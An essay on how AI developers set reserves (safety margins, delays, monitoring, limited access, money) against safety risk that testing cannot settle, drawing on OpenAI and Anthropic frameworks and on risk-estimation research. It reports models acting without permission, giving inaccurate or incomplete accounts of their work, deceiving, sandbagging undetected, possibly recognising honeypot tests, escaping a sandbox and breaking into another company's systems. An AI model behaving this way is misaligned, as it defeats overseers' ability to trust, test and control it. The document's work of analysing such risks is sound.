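# Reserves for unverified safety risk in planning the release of AI systems

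## Unverified risk and the ways to allow for it

An AI company relies largely on tests to decide whether to release a new model, to whom, and with what protections. Some questions are fairly easy to test, such as whether the model can write working code or whether it refuses a well-known harmful request. Others are harder, because failing to find a danger in a few weeks of testing is weak evidence about what millions of users will run into over several years.

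*Unverified risk* is the part of a system's possible harm that the evidence available at release neither confirms nor rules out. A *reserve* is anything a developer or regulator holds back in advance to allow for that risk, such as a few weeks of delay, a share of the company's computers, or features that most customers will not get at first. How large a reserve should be, and whether one rule could set it for everyone, depends on where the risk comes from and how a release works.

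### How a release works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out tests, reports and decisions for each of the company's most advanced models. OpenAI promised to revise the framework in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October.

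A neural network first learns from a large body of text. The developer then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Models now run code and use tools during training, so they can do damage before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore covers research, use inside the company and release to the public. During research, models stay in sandboxes (sealed computing environments). During internal use, staff test the models and watch their behaviour. Public release comes with protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

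OpenAI then runs capability tests to see whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. For instance, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical, where it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

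*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. OpenAI's testers use the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and a way to work through long tasks. Automated tests come first. Their results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or order a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies.

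Staff then list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and measure how well the safeguard works. OpenAI treats malicious users separately from a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions without anyone asking it to. Refusals and checks on who gets access help against malicious users. A developer relies more on oversight and on withholding permissions to guard against a misaligned model.

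Developers set all this out in a written justification. At OpenAI it is an internal Safeguards Report. Researchers have proposed a more demanding document, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. In the paper's example, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. A few weeks of testing could not directly establish a probability that low, so the case depends mostly on the argument.

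The public gets a system card, a summary of tests and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) amended the card for its model GPT-6 Astra on 22 and 29 September, after the release of 3 September, first to note that it had updated some of the tests and then to cover a new line of agents built on the model. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps.)

The decision to release is a matter of judgment. The advisory group may recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI attaches no number to either phrase. The group may also ask for more evidence or propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision. After release, the company monitors use, and it reviews its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working.

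### Residual risk, known faults and unverified risk

A Safeguards Report must assess *residual risk*, the risk that a developer estimates will remain after safeguards are in place. Unverified risk is risk that this estimate may have missed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) for cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is part of the residual risk, since OpenAI has measured it and added further filters behind the model's refusals. The risk that somebody will devise a jailbreak unlike any in the set is unverified.

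A fault found in testing differs from an unverified risk because nobody has to guess at it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and it also fell short in how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, relied on external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it was more deceptive than its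 predecessor. Jain said the model was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against overstepping.

A reserve does not suit a fault of this kind, because the developer knows what is wrong and has to repair it or withhold the model. It is hard for outsiders to judge how completely OpenAI repaired the fault. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Yet the successor's system card, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Jain's statement put no figure on "the bar", so an outsider cannot tell whether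 the fault had shrunk enough to meet it or the bar had changed.

OpenAI restricted its use of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, before it knew whether the model had Critical ability in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that level of ability. Its testers had not shown that the model could do what the threshold describes, but their results were too strong for them to deny that it might. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored every use of it as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

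That uncertainty lasted 25 days. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra met the Critical threshold. From then on, the restrictions on the model addressed a known ability, and the unverified part of the risk was whether the safeguards would hold.

### Where unverified risk comes from

Under-elicitation, a test's failure to bring out a model's full ability, is probably the most common cause. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a program, give it twenty attempts and no debugger, and it fails. A criminal then gives the same model a debugger and a thousand attempts, and it succeeds. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

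A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks and placed "honeypots", or tempting targets, in the surrounding security systems to see whether it would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the honeypots in 56% of one group of these tests, while Astra never did. Astra may have kept within its limits, or it may have recognised the honeypots. thezvi considers GPT-6 Astra already highly aware of evaluations, and OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

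The same doubt applies to tests of ability, because a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This is little evidence of how often it does so unprompted, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. Still, the finding weakens one of the framework's remedies, taking a conservative upper bound from results free of sandbagging, because testers first have to know which results those are.

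A model can also become more capable after release. One that loses track of a long task in a chat window may complete it a year later without further training, once someone has written a better scaffold. Whether a capability limit accounts for such gains depends on the measure it uses. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch.

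Safeguards can fail in ways that their designers did not test. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model training in an environment meant to have no internet access used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. Mint notes that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved just over a week later.

The hardest cause to allow for is harm that nobody listed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge the methods for anticipating misuse "immature" and find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. A near example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI had already listed escape from a sandbox as a danger. But it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use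 and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and the harm to an outsider came from a safety test.

### What a developer can hold back

A developer can reserve *capability distance* by treating a model as more capable than its test scores suggest, so that stronger safeguards apply before the model reaches the threshold. This gap is a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for such a margin but doesn't specify its size. Buhl and colleagues include two such allowances in their illustrative safety case. One covers a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and the other covers further training with about a tenth of the original computation. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. Capability distance suits under-elicitation and later gains, where the developer has a scale for the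 capability but may have placed the model too low on it. It doesn't help with a harm nobody thought of, because no scale exists for it, and it helps little with a model that hides its ability by an unknown amount.

*Time* gives testers a chance to settle open questions, as the 25 days did for Astra. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. A delay helps little if nobody uses it for testing or repairs, and no amount of internal testing will reproduce everything that users do.

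*Computing power and staff* are needed to monitor a model at work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computation spent on running models) that it monitors. This share varies a good deal between workloads, and OpenAI did not fix it in advance. Monitoring can catch a failed safeguard or an unforeseen harm if the problem leaves a trace and develops slowly enough for people to step in. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. In the September escape, the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Not every alert is of the most serious kind, but a fast cyberattack could be over in that time.

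Limiting *access* caps the number of people who can misuse a model and the damage they can do before the developer reacts. OpenAI, for example, first opened Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. This is one of the few reserves that work against unlisted harms, since a small release limits the damage whatever its cause. It does not protect against a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory, and it ends permanently once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can copy them.

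*Money*, whether insurance, a compensation fund or the developer's own capital, is mainly useful after the harm. If an agent deletes a shop's customer records, a payment can cover the cost of restoring them and the lost trade, leaving the shop roughly where it was. This works because the loss can be priced and the victim is still there to be paid. At the scale of what OpenAI calls severe harm, even purely financial damage would be hard to cover. Bloomberg put the company's valuation in a new funding round at $1.25 trillion, but that is what investors think the company is worth, not cash, and it would probably collapse after a disaster that cost hundreds of billions.

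The arrangement does not work for irreversible harm. If a model helps someone release a new pathogen, compensation can go only to the heirs of those who die, and it does not stop the disease from spreading. OpenAI tracks a capability in its framework only if the severe harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so the risks that have thresholds are largely those for which compensation helps least. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer, the category that includes insurance, out of their account of mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm. Insurers may well give developers a reason to take care by charging careful ones less, but the care is what lowers the risk, and developers have to take it before the release.

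## Estimating a risk that testing cannot settle

A developer setting a reserve against an unverified risk needs a rough estimate of the risk's size. Risk analysts usually start from *expected loss*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% yearly chance of $10 million in damage gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year. For harms that can happen many times, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the share that succeed and by the damage from each success. They then subtract the result for a world without AI, which leaves the harm that AI adds.

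Expected loss is a less informative figure when rare outcomes make up most of it. Suppose one AI system causes a thousand accidents a year at $1 million each, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a single $1 trillion disaster. Both have an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The first operator can estimate this from its accounts and set the money aside. The second has a 99% chance of going ten years without any loss, and its accounts would probably look the same if the true yearly chance were one in a hundred and the expected loss ten times larger. A $1 billion reserve would also cover only a thousandth of the damage from the disaster.

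People also disagree about whether to judge a risk by its expected loss alone or to give disasters extra weight. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that on either view a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. Expected loss is therefore a reasonable minimum for how seriously to take a catastrophic risk, but a poor guide to how much to hold in reserve.

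### What a run of clean tests can establish

Suppose testers run a model n times and it never fails. Call the true chance of failure on each run p. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

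After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003 per run. If the public runs the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. This is the largest number reasonably consistent with the tests, not a forecast, and the true number may well be zero. Failures on that scale would be a nuisance if they were clumsy answers and a catastrophe if they were usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

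More testing lowers the limit slowly. Lowering it to one failure a day would take 300 million clean runs, or three full days of public use, which is one reason to widen access in stages. The method is impractical for very rare catastrophes. Ruling out the yearly one-in-ten-million risk in Buhl and colleagues' example would take about 30 million years of clean operation if there were no other evidence.

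Developers often have far fewer than 10,000 runs, because the most informative tests are long and expensive. Anterola and colleagues compile results from one such test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each failed all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed all fifteen. The paper lists the success probability of all three as below 0.05. But the exact calculation gives upper limits of 26% after ten failures and 18% after fifteen (3/n slightly overestimates the limit for such small samples), and a limit below 5% would require 59 straight failures. The models completed only 11 to 16 of the steps on average, which is a fair reason to think they were some way from finishing. However, the paper defines the probability as completed attacks divided by attempts, and ten or fifteen failures are too few to show that this probability is below 0.05.

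Anterola and colleagues want stronger safeguards to start once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. They base the rule on a lower confidence limit so that a single lucky run won't trigger the safeguards. But with the kind of interval they name, one success in ten attempts puts the lower limit at about 0.25%, so a single success is enough. Testing can also miss a real capability. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts in about one of every nine such tests.

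All of this assumes the test runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Neither is usually true. If testers take 100 prompts and run each 100 times, they have 10,000 runs but perhaps not much more evidence than 100 independent trials would give, for which the limit is 3%. If their prompts all come from ordinary office work and one real request in a hundred is an attempted break-in, the model could fail on every break-in without failing a test. At 100 million runs a day, that would be a million failures, far above the supposed maximum of 30,000.

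Attackers make this worse because they don't choose requests at random. They search for one that works and then repeat it, so the failure rate can jump overnight. They may also let the model use more tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) than the testers did. In the network test, success rises steadily with the number of tokens, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of levelling off at 100 million. Ten failed attempts at 100 million tokens therefore put no limit on what a criminal could do with a billion. If a model recognises tests, as OpenAI suspects some of its own do, the clean runs only show how it behaves when it recognises a test, and adjusting n can't correct for that.

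### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A safety case for a very rare catastrophe rests mostly on its argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord and colleagues give a formula for taking this into account. With the vertical bar read as "if the argument is", it runs:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but its reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The first half of the formula comes to just under one in a million. The second half is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer spent a year refining its estimate from one in a million to one in ten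 million, the total would hardly change, so it would do much better to spend that time looking for flaws in the argument.

A 1% chance that a safety case for an AI system contains a serious flaw seems too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Retractions cover only serious errors that somebody notices. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found that about 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. None of these figures concerns AI, but safety cases for AI are a new kind of document about systems that nobody understands well, which probably makes serious flaws more likely.

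Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The analysis did mistakenly treat the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe an Earth that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but the people who switched the collider on could not have known that the flaw was harmless.

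The chance of harm if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the colliders, and it is no easier to estimate for AI. In the example above, changing it from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total to about one in 90,000, while raising it to 10% brings the total to one in a thousand. The range is wide, but even its low end is eleven times the safety case's figure.

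Extra uncertainty can often lower an estimate near the middle of the scale as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a million can fall very little and rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They say that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel. This argument is of little help to AI developers, because their own safety frameworks describe plausible ways for a model to cause a disaster.

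A second, independent argument greatly reduces the estimated risk. If it also supports an estimate of one in a million and has a 1% chance of being flawed, both arguments fail together only once in ten thousand cases, and the total risk drops to about two in a million. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

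This kind of independence is difficult to get with AI. A developer may argue that its model can't carry out a cyberattack and, separately, that the model shows no inclination to. If both claims rest on tests that the model can recognise, that one flaw undermines both. The formula still suggests a purpose for reserves such as a small first release or staff who are ready to shut the system down. They reduce the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument turns out to be unsound, though they don't make the argument any sounder.

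### Building an estimate from scenarios

Some researchers try to estimate the risk of misuse directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that borrows from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to cyberattacks. The work comes mainly from SaferAI, a research organisation.

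The researchers chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack. They used records of past attacks and expert review to set a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given task in one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Test scores do not measure risk by themselves, but they can inform the estimate because an expert can say what an attacker could probably do with a model that achieves a given score.

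The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, which could still require 50 separate estimates from each person. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and estimated again. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one person reviewed its answers for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and combined them to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

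In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss, but the size of the increase depended heavily on who estimated it. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one in the ransomware scenario. One human expert also gave a value three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

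The human results also show how a few extreme possibilities can dominate an average. The mean of their distribution lay above the range containing the middle half of the outcomes, so a typical draw from the model gave a much smaller loss than the mean. The simulated experts seem to have given extreme losses too little weight. In two scenarios, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to AI. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the language model predicted that the tools would hinder attackers, and partly because it gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Ranges that cut out unlikely but enormous losses lower the mean even if nothing has become safer.

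Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93% of it, so its scores barely distinguished advanced models from one another.

Anterola and colleagues base their own estimate of cyber risk on worldwide losses to cybercrime. Their central estimate of those losses is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, but most losses go unreported.) They consider a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a paid public interface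 provides. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion a year in harm.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks. The researchers say they guessed how much AI helps attackers and how far each kind of restricted access reduces harm. The $1 billion benchmark comes from laws that apply it to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a whole year of attacks. The conclusion that such a model needs restrictions is more reliable. The result scales with the baseline, and even the bottom of the interval gives about $13 billion, well above the benchmark. A developer can therefore be wrong about the baseline by a factor of five and still reach that conclusion, provided the other guesses aren't badly off. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to propose any number.

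### Deciding how much risk is too much

An estimate of risk is of limited use unless somebody has decided what level is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers set explicit *risk thresholds*. For example, a developer might require that a release not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already use such thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

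An airline regulator can check its risk figure against crash records and detailed knowledge of how parts fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says risk thresholds are hard to use for AI partly because AI lacks such a history and may fail in unprecedented ways. It prefers capability thresholds as a compromise because developers can measure capabilities more easily than risks.

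Koessler and colleagues mostly accept this, and would use risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would first choose the level of risk it will tolerate, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and so find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer mainly relies on when deciding whether to release the system. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures to require. The risk estimate may also inform the release decision directly, but only as one consideration among several, though it could carry more weight if estimates improve.

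The main attraction of an explicit risk limit is that it would give a reason for where a capability threshold is set. It also makes it harder for a company to decide what counts as acceptable after it has seen the results. However, Koessler and colleagues concede that a limit creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. If a company may not release a model whose risk is above one in a million, it has a reason to estimate the risk at just under that. They also note that somebody has to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to do so. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the lack of agreed criteria for intolerable risk among the field's persistent problems.

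A developer that uses risk estimates to set capability thresholds still relies on an unreliable number, but at an earlier stage. This probably reduces the temptation to cheat, because no finished product is waiting for approval, but an error affects every model later judged by the threshold. If experts can differ by a factor of ten over one ransomware scenario, a threshold based on their answers needs some room for error.

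### Words instead of numbers

Developers mostly publish their judgments in words. OpenAI's framework defines its thresholds with words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades these frameworks, gives OpenAI's 0% for stating its risk tolerance as a quantified probability and severity. Anthropic's system cards from 2026 use ratings such as "very low" and "low".

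Such ratings convey an order, since "very low" is presumably less than "low", but not a size. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. If the harm is a million deaths, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths for the first reader and one for the second. They could both agree with the rating and still disagree about whether to release the model. A rating in words is also hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues observe that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, the prediction was clearly wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

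In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer are harsher about the frameworks of five companies, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They argue that the companies list the dangers they can think of, test for those, and proceed as if the list were complete and the tests reliable. None of the frameworks gives the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, or the total risk the company is prepared to accept. The essay appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, though the series gives its writers' views and not necessarily the institute's.

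In their best example, Anthropic's policy promised a compelling case that no threat the company had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk, but Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of the policy's commitments because it did not yet understand such AI well enough. As Collman and colleagues argue, a low estimate of the danger would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not.

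Part of the criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues faulted OpenAI's 2023 framework for assuming that its tests reveal everything a model can do, but the 2025 version treats test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The complaint about missing probabilities still applies to the 2025 version, as its 0% grade indicates.

Collman and colleagues argue that a developer should publish its risk estimate even if the number is a guess that critics will attack, largely because people can't correct an estimate they can't see. They would count even "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" as an estimate, and the difference between 20%, 2% and 0.2% matters a great deal in practice. They don't entirely follow their own advice, since their essay calls the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster "very high" without giving a number.

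There is a persuasive case for publishing rough estimates of the risk, though not for obeying them mechanically. A rough number can mislead if a developer treats it as a measurement or lowers it to get under a limit. But the developer has to judge the risk anyway to release the model, and keeping that judgment in words does not make it more accurate. The estimate can also be a range. A developer could write that it puts the chance of a catastrophe between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, and that most of this risk comes from the possibility that its tests missed something, which would let outsiders argue about the tests.

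## Safety margins below capability thresholds

The simplest way to leave room for error around a capability threshold is to tighten safeguards before a model reaches it. Suppose a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out eight of the ten steps in making a nerve agent, and tightens its safeguards once tests show it can do five. The gap between five and eight is the safety margin. If the tests miss two steps the model can do, the developer still acts in time. A model that scores four gets no extra safeguards, but it would have to gain four more steps after release to become dangerous.

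Some developers have set a fixed safety margin, measured in training compute. Others set no fixed margin and treat a model as over the threshold whenever they cannot show that it is under.

### The sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set a numerical safety margin. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models of the time needed ASL-2 safeguards. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become that dangerous. It promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in its effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

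*Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a developer that adopts it without reducing its computation doubles its effective compute. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from results, such as how well a model predicts text. A model has six times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with six times the training computation.

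The sixfold safety margin is larger than the fourfold interval between tests. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning threshold and Anthropic doesn't test it again until its effective compute has grown fourfold. Its effective compute would still have to grow by another 50% for the model to become dangerous (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5), and training could continue within that remaining margin while staff ran the tests.

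The tests themselves were tied much more loosely to the factor of six. For self-replication, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as writing a program that spreads to badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic described the 50% mark as a conservative choice that provided the buffer, but published no calculation linking it to a factor of six. If the tries are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass any one task 65% of the time and would fail to set off the alarm in nearly a quarter of all rounds of testing. Anthropic expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher.

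If the tests gave a warning, Anthropic would activate the ASL-3 safeguards needed to hold such a model, or pause training if they weren't ready. If a model had already passed the danger level, staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. If they found that they had under-elicited a model already on sale, they would stop offering it to new customers, though Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually let existing customers keep using it. Training could also resume if Anthropic found that the buffer was larger than sixfold and wrote new tests. Resuming is reasonable if the original tests are too sensitive, but a company with a paused model has a strong motive to conclude that they are.

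### Why the number disappeared

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used similar intervals in its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned early-warning tests with an "adequate" buffer, but didn't specify the buffer's size. The February 2025 revision kept the early-warning tests and dropped both intervals.

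Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted thirteen months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques, so staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts. The latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

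Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise one. It kept the fourfold trigger for a full round of tests but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, since the shorter deadline had left staff too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Instead of using a numerical buffer, Anthropic had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Such enhancements are improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to a finished model. Anthropic left room for them in case someone stole the model or modified it through the company's fine-tuning service, but conceded that their effect was very difficult to estimate.

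Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger too. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains neither a compute interval nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. Something like effective compute now appears only in a footnote that illustrates what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed.

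Anthropic was honest to drop a number that it could not measure, but the number had still been useful. Anthropic could not have reported that its tests fell short of the sixfold buffer if it had never published one. It is much harder to tell when a company has fallen short of a standard like "sufficiently far".

### What an improvement after training is worth

The main evidence on how large a margin needs to be comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five types of technique that developers apply to a finished model: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and ways of generating data. Each technique helps with different tasks, so they converted the improvements to a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If giving a model a web browser improves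 its score as much as using five times the training computation would, the browser's gain is five. Most of the techniques had gains above five, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

On these figures, a sixfold buffer would absorb one typical improvement and leave almost nothing for the next, and the best techniques would each exceed it. The figures also make the gaps in Anthropic's testing look more serious. Step-by-step reasoning is a prompting method, and taking the best of several answers is a way of choosing among solutions. If either would have been worth a factor of five in the tests that lacked it, most of the buffer was used up before testing began.

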